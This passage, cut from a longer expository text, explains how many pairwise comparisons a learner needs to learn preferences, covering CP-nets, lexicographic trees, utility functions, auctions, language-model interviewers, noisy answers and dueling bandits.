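A learner with enough comparisons still has to find a network that agrees with them. This is manageable for swaps, because a swap about ticket class gives information about only one row of the table for ticket class. The learner can therefore try each possible set of parents and check whether any two answers conflict. With 20 attributes and at most two parents, there are 191 sets to try for each attribute. The learner can then build the network one attribute at a time, taking parents only from attributes already in the network to avoid cycles. For a fixed *k*, the work grows roughly as *n*^*k*.

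Pairs that differ in two attributes are harder to use. Suppose a diner prefers fish soup with red wine to vegetable soup with white wine. In a CP-net, this preference must come from a chain of swaps, which can change either the soup or the wine first. If the soup changes first, the diner must prefer fish soup when the wine is white and red wine when the soup is fish. If the wine changes first, the diner must prefer red wine when the soup is vegetable and fish soup when the wine is red. The learner must therefore choose between two sets of rows for each answer, and the choices for different answers may conflict.

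In *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*, Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009) proved that the general problem is NP-hard. Alanazi and colleagues explain that this holds for any fixed limit of two or more parents, even if no pair differs in more than two attributes. Dimopoulos and colleagues also found that a fast algorithm exists for a class of pairs they call transparent. For complete acyclic networks, every swap is transparent. In *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*, Michael and Papageorgiou later tested the algorithm in practice and gave an efficient way to check whether a pair is transparent.

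NP-hardness concerns computing time and doesn't raise the number of comparisons needed. With 20 attributes and at most two parents each, there are fewer than 10⁶⁵ networks. A network that is wrong more than 10% of the time has less than a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of agreeing with all of 1,450 random comparisons. So if the learner has unlimited time to search for a network that fits, 1,450 random comparisons are enough for 90% accuracy with 95% certainty, whatever kinds of pairs are compared.

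A learner that can't choose its questions may get few swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in exactly one attribute. If outcomes have 20 yes-or-no attributes, two picked independently at random differ in ten on average, and only about one pair in 52,000 is a swap.

### Attributes in order of importance

Some preferences are easier to fit to arbitrary pairs. *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, by Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, gives the example of a computer buyer who prefers any laptop to any desktop. Among laptops, the buyer prefers yellow to black, and considers the DVD drive only if the colours are the same, preferring a writer to a reader. Among desktops, the drive matters more than the colour, and black is better than yellow.

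A *lexicographic preference tree* represents preferences of this kind. To compare two computers, the learner starts at the top of the tree and goes down until it reaches an attribute on which they differ. That attribute alone decides which computer is preferred. Both the order of importance and the preferred values may depend on attributes higher up. Unlike a CP-net, the tree ranks every pair of outcomes.

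Booth and colleagues calculated how many answers it takes to identify a tree when the learner may ask about any pair. If neither the order of importance nor the preferred values depend on anything, the number is *n* + log₂(*n*!), or about 82 for 20 attributes. The *n* answers give the preferred values, and the rest give the order. Their formulas for the other cases lead to much higher numbers:

| Order of importance | Preferred values | Answers needed for 20 attributes |
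|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Unconditional | 82 |
| Conditional | Unconditional | about 770,000 |
| Unconditional | Conditional | about 1.05 million |
| Conditional | Conditional | about 1.8 million |

The VC dimension rises just as sharply, from *n* when nothing is conditional to 2^*n* − 1 when the preferred values are conditional, the same as for CP-nets with no limit on parents. For 20 attributes and 90% accuracy, the PAC formula gives 230 random comparisons in the first case and about 10.5 million in the second. Booth and colleagues call this result "rather negative", but point out that decision trees have a VC dimension of the same order and often work well in practice. Their figures are for preference trees that can branch at every level, and they suggest keeping the tree small by letting only the top two levels be conditional.

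Fitting a tree to error-free comparisons is usually easy. The learner picks an attribute whose values it can rank without contradicting any comparison, sets aside the comparisons that this attribute decides, and repeats this in each branch. Booth and colleagues proved that this method finds a suitable tree if one exists, even when both the order of importance and the preferred values are conditional. If only the order of importance is conditional, however, a choice in one branch can make another branch impossible to complete, and the problem is NP-complete. Fully conditional trees therefore need far more comparisons than CP-nets with two parents, but may need far less computation. If some answers are wrong, finding the tree that contradicts the fewest of them is hard in every case.

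Some evidence suggests that people choose this way. Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, had people choose between immigrants to admit, Senate candidates and climate policies, with 30 choices on each topic. Each option had six attributes with two values each. When the two options always differed in all six, the statistical model classified 53.7% of people as deciding by their most important attribute alone and 29.8% as weighing all the attributes. When options could share some values, the figures were 44.6% and 39.9%.

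Someone who gives one attribute an overwhelming weight makes the same choices as someone who looks only at that attribute, so choices alone can't distinguish them. Banavar and Bansak also measured response times, and the people whom the model classified as using simpler strategies responded faster. The strategy they tested has an unconditional order of importance, so the results don't show that people's preferences follow the conditional trees that take so many comparisons to learn. But most people's classification changed between topics, which suggests that a learner shouldn't assume that someone who ignores minor attributes in one setting will do so in another.

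### Which pairs can people answer?

The calculations so far treat all pairs as equally easy to compare, although two laptops that differ in a single feature are probably easier than two that each have a feature the other lacks.

*Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity* (Jonker, Donkers and colleagues, 2018) tested whether comparisons are easier when the two options share some attributes. Each of 3,320 Dutch adults compared 21 pairs of health states, described by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. For some participants, all five attributes differed in every pair, while for others only two did. Holding three attributes equal made choices 30% more consistent and reduced the share of people who gave up from 13.7% to 9.6%. When the researchers also used shades of purple to show how severe each problem was, consistency rose by more than 60% and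 only 7.3% gave up.

Consistency here means how strongly a difference in value affects the choice, relative to random error. In the Bradley–Terry model, making choices 30% more consistent has the same effect as making every score difference 30% larger. If people choose the better of two options 73% of the time when all five attributes differ, they would choose it about 79% of the time in the easier format.

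People may deal with a difficult pair by ignoring some of its attributes. According to *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, people considered only two of five attributes on average when the options shared no values, and three when they shared some. A learner that sees only pairs differing in every attribute can therefore miss most of a person's preferences. If someone decides by the most important attribute, it will settle every such pair, and the learner will find out nothing about the others however many answers it collects.

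Pairs that differ in more attributes would give survey designers more information if people answered them equally well. But in *Too many choices can spoil the research* (2008), Louviere, Islam and colleagues found that designs meant to get the most information from each answer led to less consistent choices. The format can also shift the answers in one direction. *The Fold-in, Fold-out Design for DCE Choice Tasks* describes a survey about lung disease with 15 attributes in several groups. Letting the attributes in a group have different levels, instead of giving them all the same level, made the choices harder and gave the group more weight in people's decisions. Collecting more answers in the same format would reduce random errors but not this shift.

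None of these experiments tested swaps. Swaps would be of little use in a health survey, because researchers already know that people prefer less pain. They want to know how much mobility someone would give up to have less of it. Likewise, the computer buyer's answers to all 12 swaps would not show whether they prefer a yellow laptop with a DVD reader or a black one with a DVD writer.

Pairs that differ in two attributes can reveal an order of importance without people having to consider every attribute at once. Suppose a person has unconditional preferences over 20 yes-or-no attributes and always decides by the most important one that differs. Twenty swaps give the preferred values. The learner can then find which of two attributes matters more by offering two outcomes, each better on one of them and equal on the rest. An efficient method sorts all 20 attributes in at most 62 of these comparisons.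 The total is then at most 82, and no learner can guarantee fewer, even if it may ask about any pair. If the person instead weighs attributes against each other, the order isn't enough, because two minor advantages may together outweigh a major one.

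## How many comparisons does a numerical utility function need?

To predict whether two minor advantages outweigh a major one, a learner has to know how much each matters. A *utility function* represents this by giving every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. It therefore also ranks pairs in which each option is better on some attribute. But a learner can always estimate a number more precisely, so exact identification is no longer a sensible goal. How many comparisons the learner needs depends on the precision required, how the attributes interact, and how soon it has enough information to make a good decision.

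### Questions about gambles

Suppose a renter wants a balcony and a parking space, and the flats differ in nothing else. If the balcony is worth 0.6 and the parking space 0.4, a flat with both has a utility of 1, one with only a balcony 0.6, one with only parking 0.4, and one with neither 0. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 put the four flats in the same order, so no comparison between two flats can show which weights are right.

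A gamble can distinguish a renter who gives the balcony a weight of 0.6 from one who gives it 0.9. The learner asks whether the renter would rather have the flat with only a balcony, or a lottery with a 70% chance of the flat with both and a 30% chance of the flat with neither. The lottery has an expected utility of 0.7, so the renter with a weight of 0.6 takes the lottery and the one with 0.9 takes the flat. This kind of question is called a *standard gamble*. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0. Any other outcome has a utility of *p* if the person finds it exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and otherwise the worst.

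Comparisons without risk reveal more about the weights when the outcomes differ in several attributes. If some flats also have a storage room, the learner can ask whether a balcony is better than parking and storage together. A "yes" means that the balcony has more than half the total weight. After all such questions, a range of weights is still possible, but all of them lead to the same choices between flats. The learner needs to narrow the range further only for decisions that involve risk. When one attribute is money, the learner can use it as the scale instead and ask whether a balcony is worth another 50 euros of rent.

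People find it difficult to answer questions about gambles. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a typical medical example. A patient with a limiting health condition is asked whether they would take a pill that cures it with probability *p* and otherwise causes a painless death. The paper reports that people need training before they can answer such questions, that many still contradict themselves, and that different ways of asking give very different utilities for the same person. Answers are least reliable near the point of indifference, which is where a learner has to ask questions to estimate utilities precisely.

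### Twenty weights

The simplest utility function is *additive*. It scores each attribute separately and adds up the scores:

*u*(*x*) = λ₁*v*₁(*x*₁) + λ₂*v*₂(*x*₂) + … + λₙ*v*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

Here *v*ᵢ rates the values of attribute *i* from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and λᵢ is the attribute's weight. The formula holds only if the person doesn't care how the attributes are combined. Suppose a renter can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives either a flat with both a balcony and parking or a flat with neither, and the second gives either a flat with only a balcony or a flat with only parking. Both tosses give an even chance of each feature, so a renter with an additive utility finds them equally good. A renter who badly needs at least one of the two features prefers the second toss.

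With 20 yes-or-no attributes, 20 swaps show which value of each attribute the person prefers. The 20 weights add up to 1, so the learner needs to find only 19. To learn one weight, the learner describes an outcome that has the better value only on that attribute, and asks whether the person prefers it to a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. If the chance of the best outcome is one half, the answer shows whether the weight is above or below one half. Each further question halves the remaining range, so six questions narrow it to 1/64. The 19 weights take 19 × 6 = 114 answers, or 134 with the swaps.

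A range of 1/64 is still imprecise, because it is almost a third of the average weight of 1/20. When two outcomes differ in ten attributes, the errors can add up to 0.08, more than the average weight, even if the learner places each weight in the middle of its range. The twentieth weight is less certain than the others because the learner finds it by subtraction, and measuring it directly takes six more questions. Greater precision takes fairly few extra questions, however. Ten questions per weight, or 190 in all, reduce each range to about 1/1,000.

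Halving every range separately wastes some questions. At most one of the 20 weights can exceed one half, so the person will answer "no" to at least 18 of the 19 opening questions. A version of the counting bound that compares volumes instead of numbers of possibilities gives a minimum of 58 answers for the same precision, about half of 114. A more efficient learner treats the possible weights as a single region and chooses each question to shrink it. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) takes this approach and, like the figure of 114, assumes that the person never makes a mistake.

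### Attributes that interact

An additive utility can't represent a diner whose choice of wine depends on the soup. A *generalized additive* utility can, because it scores groups of attributes instead of single ones, and the groups may overlap. Suppose a dinner consists of soup, wine and cheese. The wine has to suit both the soup and the cheese, but the soup and the cheese don't affect each other. The utility is then

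*u*(soup, wine, cheese) = *u*₁(soup, wine) + *u*₂(wine, cheese).

A numerical utility function can also describe the diner who cares most about matching soup and wine, whose CP-net contains a cycle. It assigns high scores to the two matching combinations.

The overlap makes it harder to know what to ask. If we add five points to every combination with red wine in *u*₁ and subtract five from every combination with red wine in *u*₂, no dinner's total changes. But with fish soup, *u*₁ may now be higher for red wine than for white, when before it was lower. A question about soup and wine alone therefore has no definite answer.

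The solution, which goes back to the decision theorist Fishburn, is to choose a reference dinner, such as vegetable soup and hard cheese with some wine, and measure everything from there. For example, the utility of fish soup with white wine and soft cheese follows from three other dinners with white wine:

*u*(fish, white, soft) = *u*(fish, white, hard) + *u*(vegetable, white, soft) − *u*(vegetable, white, hard).

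If those three have utilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the fourth has a utility of 0.9. In this way, six of the eight dinners determine the other two.

*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012; first published in 2005) notes that an earlier method by Gonzales and Perny required the utilities of such complete outcomes, which people can't judge when there are many attributes. The paper proves that the learner can mostly ask about one group of attributes at a time. Each question has to fix only the attributes that share a group with the ones being asked about, and can leave out the rest. For *m* groups, the learner then needs at most 2*m* utilities of complete outcomes to put all the groups on the same scale, as many as for an additive utility with *m* attributes.

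How many numbers the learner has to find depends on the size of the groups. A group of *g* yes-or-no attributes has 2^*g* combinations, so each attribute added to a group doubles its table. For 20 attributes, and six answers for each number, the totals are:

| Groups that interact | Free numbers | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (additive) | 19 | 114 |
| Ten separate pairs | 29 | 174 |
| Five separate groups of four | 74 | 444 |
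| All 190 possible pairs | 209 | 1,254 |
| Two separate groups of ten | 2,045 | 12,270 |
| One group of 20 | 1,048,574 | 6,291,444 |

The number of comparisons grows much as it does for CP-nets when the number of parents rises. But the table's figures are for a learner that already knows the groups. Braziunas and Boutilier also take the groups as given, and say that methods for finding them are of primary importance. For CP-nets, most of the comparisons went into finding or ruling out dependencies, so the table probably understates the number of comparisons needed by a wide margin.

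Their main test case is a customer renting a car described by 26 attributes, with about 62 billion possible configurations. Defining the utility function over thirteen groups of at most five attributes reduces it to 378 numbers. At six answers each, learning them would still take 2,268 questions, far more than a customer would answer.

### Ranking items whose features are known

Sometimes the learner only has to rank a list of existing items. Suppose 1,000 films lie on a map where similar films are close together, and a viewer prefers films closer to some ideal point. The learner knows the map but not the ideal point. Jamieson and Nowak studied this model for maps with any number of dimensions *d* in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011). The model also covers additive utilities, where each item's coordinates are its known scores on *d* attributes.

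The line halfway between two films, at right angles to the line joining them, splits the map in two, and the viewer's answer shows which side their ideal point is on. The lines for all the pairs divide the map into cells, and every ideal point within a cell produces the same ranking. Ten films on a flat map have at most 916 possible rankings, out of 3,628,800 orders. For 1,000 films the maximum is about 1.2 × 10¹¹, so the counting bound is 37 answers, compared with 8,530 for an arbitrary ranking.

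Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm gets close to that bound. It adds the films in random order and requires a human comparison of a pair only if the halfway line crosses the region where the ideal point may still lie. Otherwise, earlier answers already determine which film is preferred. After *j* films, the region is so small that the chance of a new line crossing it is at most proportional to *d*/*j*². The next film can be compared with *j* others, so it requires, on average, at most a number of questions proportional to *d*/*j*. Summed over *m* films, this gives a total of order *d* log *m*.

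Asking about randomly chosen pairs is far less efficient. To be sure of the whole ranking, the learner must ask about every pair whose line borders the viewer's cell, because each border separates that ranking from a neighbouring one. A cell on a flat map has at least two borders, and a random half of all pairs includes both of those pairs only about a quarter of the time. For an even chance of identifying the ranking of 1,000 films, the learner would need to ask about at least 353,000 of the 499,500 pairs.

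This contrast applies only to exact rankings. On a flat map, the VC dimension of the possible answers is at most 3, so the PAC formula from the previous section gives about 60 random comparisons for 90% accuracy with 95% certainty, however many films there are. Nearly all the additional random comparisons needed for an exact ranking serve to order films that the viewer likes about equally.

The result for chosen pairs also requires that the learner know the items' positions and that the answers contain no errors. The figure is an average over all possible rankings, assuming each is equally likely. Even on a flat map, some arrangements give a cell *m* − 1 borders, and the worst case for 1,000 films is then at least 999 comparisons.

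In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the counting bound. Jamieson and Nowak also tested a version that tolerates mistakes, using people's judgments of how similar 100 sounds were. With a two-dimensional map of the sounds, it used judgments on about 14.5% of the pairs and got 31% of all pairs wrong. With a three-dimensional map, the figures were 18.5% and 29%. But the maps, which they had fitted to all of the judgments, did not fit 23% and 21% of the pairs. Most of the errors therefore came from the maps or from inconsistent judgments, and asking people about more pairs would not have removed them.

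### Stopping before the weights are known

A learner that only has to recommend something can stop asking for comparisons once the remaining uncertainty has little or no effect on its choice. Researchers have developed two main ways to decide when to stop.

Suppose a renter is choosing among three flats and cares only about size and location. Size has an unknown weight *w* between 0 and 1, and location has weight 1 − *w*. A large suburban flat scores 1 for size and 0 for location, so its utility is *w*. A small central flat scores 0 for size and 1 for location, so its utility is 1 − *w*. A third flat scores 0.6 on both, so its utility is 0.6 whatever the weight.

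The *minimax regret* method prepares for the worst case. The regret of a choice is the utility the renter loses by not getting the best flat. For each flat, the learner finds the largest regret that any weight consistent with the answers could produce, and it recommends the flat for which this number is smallest. In symbols, it picks the outcome *x* that achieves

min over *x* of max over *x′* and *u* of [*u*(*x′*) − *u*(*x*)],

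where *x′* is any available outcome and *u* any utility function that fits the answers so far.

Before any question, the learner recommends the third flat. It then asks whether the renter prefers the suburban flat to the central one, which shows whether *w* is above one half. Suppose the renter does:

| Flat | Utility | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban | *w* | 1 | 0.1 |
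| Central | 1 − *w* | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The learner now recommends the suburban flat, and the renter can lose at most 0.1 by taking it. If the renter had said no, the learner would have recommended the central flat, with the same maximum loss. By also asking whether the renter prefers the suburban flat to the third one, the learner can be certain of recommending the best flat. If the renter says yes, *w* may still be anything from 0.6 to 1, but the suburban flat is the best choice for every value in that range.

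The *Bayesian* method starts from a probability distribution over utility functions, which may come from earlier users, and is designed to give a good result on average. If every *w* is equally likely, the third flat has the highest expected utility, 0.6. After the renter compares the suburban and central flats, the preferred one has an expected utility of 0.75, so the *value of information* of this question is 0.15. Comparing the suburban and third flats first has a value of 0.14. The learner therefore starts with the suburban and central flats. If it then stops, its expected loss is 0.01. If earlier renters had all given size a weight below 0.4, every question would have a value of zero, and the learner could recommend the central flat without asking anything.

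These methods greatly reduce the number of questions. In Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental utility elicitation with the minimax regret decision criterion*, the learner asks about standard gambles chosen to reduce regret. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues) introduced a strategy that compares the current recommendation only with the outcome that could make it look worst, and asks about the number that contributes most to the difference. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) applied a version of this strategy to the rental cars. It cut the largest possible regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, although 378 numbers were unknown.

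In that experiment, plain comparisons within a group worked well for about the first ten questions, but after that the learner did better with gambles. Only strategies that included some questions about complete outcomes could reduce regret to zero.

Braziunas and Boutilier's earlier experiment with the same cars used the Bayesian method. It at least halved the loss in utility after 50 questions, while a learner that picked questions at random reduced the loss by at most 20% after 100. After 20 to 30 questions, the calculated value of every remaining question was usually zero. The Bayesian learner might still not have found the best car, because the calculation looks only one question ahead and misses cases where two answers together would change the recommendation but neither would alone.

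Even fewer questions may be enough with good information about earlier users. Chajewska and colleagues tested their method on decisions about prenatal testing, where tests such as amniocentesis can detect Down's syndrome but carry a risk of miscarriage. Their model had 108 outcomes. They used utilities that an earlier study had recorded from 51 pregnant women, estimated the distribution of utilities from four fifths of the women, and tested the method on the rest. Depending on the mother's age, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions when it tolerated a larger expected loss, and 5.9 to 9.0 when it tolerated a smaller one. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 with the larger tolerance and at most 0.015 with the smaller. But the largest loss for any one woman with the larger tolerance was 0.28, which a minimax regret rule with a strict limit would not have allowed.

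The early questions were also relatively easy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first was on average 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference, and the second was 0.21 away.

These figures all rest on computed answers. Braziunas and Boutilier simulated their customers, and Chajewska and colleagues worked out the women's answers from their recorded utilities, so nobody could hesitate or make a mistake. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) reports a study that asked people who should have priority for a donor heart. After learning an additive utility for each participant, the method correctly predicted 75.8% of their answers to ten further random questions, compared with about half for guessing. The participants who gave up did so after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers excluded them from the results. A method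 that needs 40 answers may therefore work only for unusually patient people.

### When a decision requires every number

Stopping early works in these examples because many of the unknown numbers don't affect the decision. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that stopping early doesn't always help. Suppose an auctioneer wants to divide *L* different items between bidders so that the total value is as high as possible. A bidder may value a bundle at more or less than the sum of its parts, so there are 2^*L* − 1 values to learn, one for each bundle. For 30 items, this is more than a billion. Even with two bidders, the auctioneer needs at least 2^*L* − 1 numbers to be sure of finding the best division.

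The proof uses pairs of bidders for whom every division of the items has the same total value. Suppose the items are a sofa and an armchair. Ana values the sofa at 3, the armchair at 4 and both at 10, while Ben values them at 6, 7 and 10. If Ana gets the sofa and Ben the armchair, the total is 3 + 7 = 10. If they swap, it is 4 + 6 = 10, and giving both items to either bidder also makes 10. If Ana valued the sofa alone even slightly more, giving her the sofa and Ben the armchair would be better than any other division. The same is true for every bundle, so the auctioneer can't leave any value out. A bidder like Ben exists for every set of values Ana might have.

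Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help much. With two bidders, the auctioneer can always get at least half of the highest possible total by selling everything to whoever bids more for the lot. Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing more than half can take a number of bits that grows exponentially with *L*, at least 155 million for 30 items. For some distributions of values, even averaging more than half takes exponentially many bits.

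Knowing that the values have a simple structure does help. If each bidder's values are additive, *L* numbers are enough. If the items are identical, so that bidders care only how many they get, the auctioneer can come close to the best division with a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of *L*. If the auctioneer knows only that each extra item is worth less to a bidder who already has more, finding the best division still takes exponentially many numbers, but giving each item in turn to the bidder who values it most secures at least half of the maximum total value.

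### Language models as interviewers

Nisan and Segal's bound covers every form of communication, so it still applies if a bidder writes a letter instead of answering questions. But real preferences are rarely as hard to describe as the ones in the proof. A single sentence like "I only want the headphones if I also get the tablet" gives information about the value of many bundles. Several research groups have used language models to take advantage of such statements.

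*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) simulated auctions of six items in which a program questions each bidder and bids for them. With a classical method, which learns the values of bundles one by one, the auctions reached 75% of the highest possible total value after ten interactions per bidder. This took four interactions when a language model also estimated the values of bundles it hadn't asked about, and two when it began with an open question. But to learn the values exactly, a hybrid that started with the language model and then switched to the classical method needed about ten more interactions than the classical method alone.

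Counting interactions favors the language model, because a comparison yields at most one bit of information, while a paragraph can yield hundreds but takes the person more time. The experiment also used simulated bidders, and the same small OpenAI model from 2024 played both the bidders and their interviewers. The model may predict the preferences of its own copy more easily than those of someone else.

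*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces all of the student's comparisons with free text. Each simulated student describes their taste in university courses once, and a language model answers comparisons for them. This raised the value of the students' timetables by 19.3% over what they would have got from filling in a form, compared with 14.2% when the students answered 20 comparisons themselves. The language model was right in more than 71% of comparisons, and it could answer as many as the system needed. But another language model wrote the descriptions from a complete list of each student's utilities, and real students may leave out much of what matters to them.

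Other systems use a language model to phrase the questions and a Bayesian calculation to choose them. *BED-LLM* (2025) asked 200 simulated users about their taste in films and made better recommendations than a model that chose its own questions. *GUIDE* (2026) selects each question for the information it should provide, and can choose between comparisons, free text and questions about rules. The rules are meant for conditional preferences, which *GUIDE* can't express by changing attribute weights.

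A language model can also provide the starting distribution when there are no earlier users. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), the model estimates a user's trade-offs, such as how much they would pay for a feature, before the user has made any choices. Across seven data sets, these estimates were as useful as data from about 6 to 40 surveyed users. Most of the benefit came from general information about the task rather than information about the individual. The estimates were also far too confident, which leads a Bayesian learner to stop too soon.

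A model's estimates from a description of someone's preferences may not form a utility function. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that read such a description and then price single items, or state what price change would make two offers equally attractive. If the answers came from one set of utilities, the prices of two items would determine the difference in value between them, but the judgments were inconsistent. Asking the model more questions can't reveal the person's utilities if its answers don't fit any utility function.

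The least encouraging result comes from a study of real people. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about moral and personal dilemmas. No part of the interview reliably helped a model predict these answers better than it could with no information about the person, or better than choosing the majority's answer. Follow-up questions that the interviewer adapted to the person were no better than fixed ones. The transcripts did help predict participants' personality types, so they contained some information about each person. But they did not show how each person weighs conflicting values, which is what comparisons measure.

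## How many more comparisons do inconsistent answers require?

Most of the counts so far are for a person who never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that each answer is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. The method for CP-nets with at most one parent per attribute asks two test questions about each attribute and looks for a parent if the answers conflict. If a preference is unconditional, the two answers will still conflict 37.5% of the time. With 20 attributes whose preferences are unconditional, the learner will on average search for seven or eight parents that don't exist.

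Asking every question several times protects against errors from inconsistent answers. The number of repeats needed depends mainly on Δ, the gap between the probability of a right answer and one half.

### The cost of one reliable answer

Suppose the learner asks the same question *r* times and goes with the majority. On average, a share ½ + Δ of the answers is right. The majority can be wrong only if the actual share falls short of that average by at least Δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits the chance of such a shortfall to e^(−2*r*Δ²). To keep it below δ, the learner needs

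*r* = ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²)

repeats, rounded up. For a person who is right 75% of the time, Δ is 0.25, and 24 repeats make one answer 95% reliable.

Learning a CP-net takes many comparisons, and one wrong majority answer can spoil the result. With 20 attributes and at most one parent each, 135 error-free comparisons are always enough. The chance that at least one of 135 majority answers is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. For 95% confidence in the whole network, the learner can therefore allow each majority answer an error probability of 0.05/135, or about 0.00037. The formula then gives 64 repeats of each comparison, or 8,640 answers in all, but an exact calculation shows that 41 repeats, or 5,535 answers, are enough.

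The gap matters far more than the confidence level:

| Answers that are right | Gap | Repeats per comparison | Total for 135 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 25 | 3,375 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 64 | 8,640 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 396 | 53,460 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,581 | 213,435 |
| 52.5% | 0.025 | 6,321 | 853,335 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of repeats. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the repeats in the second row only from 64 to 95.

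A real person's gaps vary, because people are less consistent when two options are almost equally good. Suppose a person picks the better value 75% of the time for 19 of the attributes, but only 52.5% of the time for the last one, because they care little about it. The learner may need seven comparisons to find that attribute's parent and preferences, and these take 44,247 answers. The other 128 comparisons take 8,192 answers in total, so about five sixths of all the answers are spent on the attribute that matters least to the person.

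A learner can avoid this by giving up exact identification and accepting either answer whenever the gap is below 0.1. It then needs at most 396 repeats of each comparison, or 2,772 answers for all seven.

### Stopping early and searching under uncertainty

Repeating each comparison a fixed number of times wastes answers, because the first few often agree so strongly that the rest can't change the result. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* analyses a learner that updates its probabilities after every answer and stops when the probability of error is low enough. If answers are right 75% of the time, each one triples the odds of the option it favours. An error probability of 0.00037 corresponds to odds of about 2,700 to 1. Reaching those odds takes eight triplings, so the learner stops when one option leads by eight answers. The better option's lead grows by half an answer per question on average,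 so each comparison takes about 16 questions and all 135 take about 2,160.

Both this rule and the fixed 64 repeats require the learner to know how often the person errs. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) uses a stopping rule that works for any gap. It stops repeating a comparison once the share of answers for one option is further from one half than chance could plausibly explain after that many answers. For a person who is right 75% of the time, it stops after roughly 150 answers at the same confidence level, so not knowing the gap can add more answers than early stopping saves.

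The learner can save more comparisons where they build on each other. Up to 95 of the 135 comparisons are steps in a binary search for a parent, and the learner doesn't have to be sure of one step before taking the next. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, analyse a method that keeps a weight for each candidate. After every answer, it raises the weights of the candidates that fit the answer relative to those that don't, here by a factor of three. It chooses questions that divide the total weight about evenly. If an early answer is wrong, the true candidate loses weight but isn't eliminated, and later answers restore its weight.

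An answer that is wrong with probability *p* carries at most

*I*(*p*) = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information, which is 0.19 bits for *p* = 0.25. Searching among *m* candidates takes about log₂ *m* / *I*(*p*) answers, plus a number proportional to log(1/δ). With a fixed number of repeats at every step, the total is roughly the product of the two logarithms instead of their sum. For a million candidates and 95% confidence, repeating each of 20 steps takes 960 answers. The best possible method takes about 111, according to the main terms of a formula in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*.

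With only 19 candidate parents there is less to gain. The same formula gives about 51 answers per search, compared with 80 for five comparisons that each stop early, and the terms it leaves out may matter in such a short list. For the whole network, the figures are:

| Method | Answers for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 64 repeats of every comparison | 8,640 |
| Stopping when one option leads by eight | about 2,160 on average |
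| The same, with noisy binary search for the parents | about 1,600 on average |
| Minimum for any method | about 520 on average |

The minimum comes from the counting bound of 104 error-free answers. Each inconsistent answer provides at most 0.19 bits instead of one, so the learner needs more than five times as many answers. Allowing the learner to be wrong 5% of the time lowers that number slightly.

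For sorting, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* gives the exact factor by which errors multiply the work in long lists:

1/*I*(*p*) + 1 / ((1 − 2*p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*)).

Inconsistent answers multiply the number of comparisons needed by about 2.3 if 10% of answers are wrong and 6.6 if 25% are wrong. Part of this factor covers the information needed to find the order, and the rest covers the repeated comparisons that confirm which of two neighbours ranks higher.

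### Finding the best option

Often a learner only needs to find the best option on a list. *Dueling bandits* are a mathematical model of this task, in which the learner repeatedly picks two of *N* options and sees which one the person prefers. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines, because in the original problem a gambler tries several machines to find out which pays best. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the field. In the standard version, each pair has a fixed probability that the person will prefer one option to the other, and each answer is independent of the others.

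The probabilities don't have to come from scores, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model, so preferences may run in a circle. Consider a renter who usually chooses whichever of two flats is better on more points:

| Flat | Rent | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

A is better than B on rent and size, B is better than C on rent and location, and C is better than A on size and location. Suppose the renter prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time.

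A *Condorcet winner* is an option that the person prefers to each of the others more than half the time. This example has none, because each flat loses to another one. A *Borda winner* is the option with the highest average probability of being preferred to the others. A's average is (90% + 40%)/2 = 65%, C's is 50% and B's is 35%, so A is the Borda winner. But the renter usually prefers C to A, so if somebody else takes flat B, C becomes the Borda winner. The Borda winner depends on which other options are on the list. Pooling answers from different people produces averages of a similar kind.

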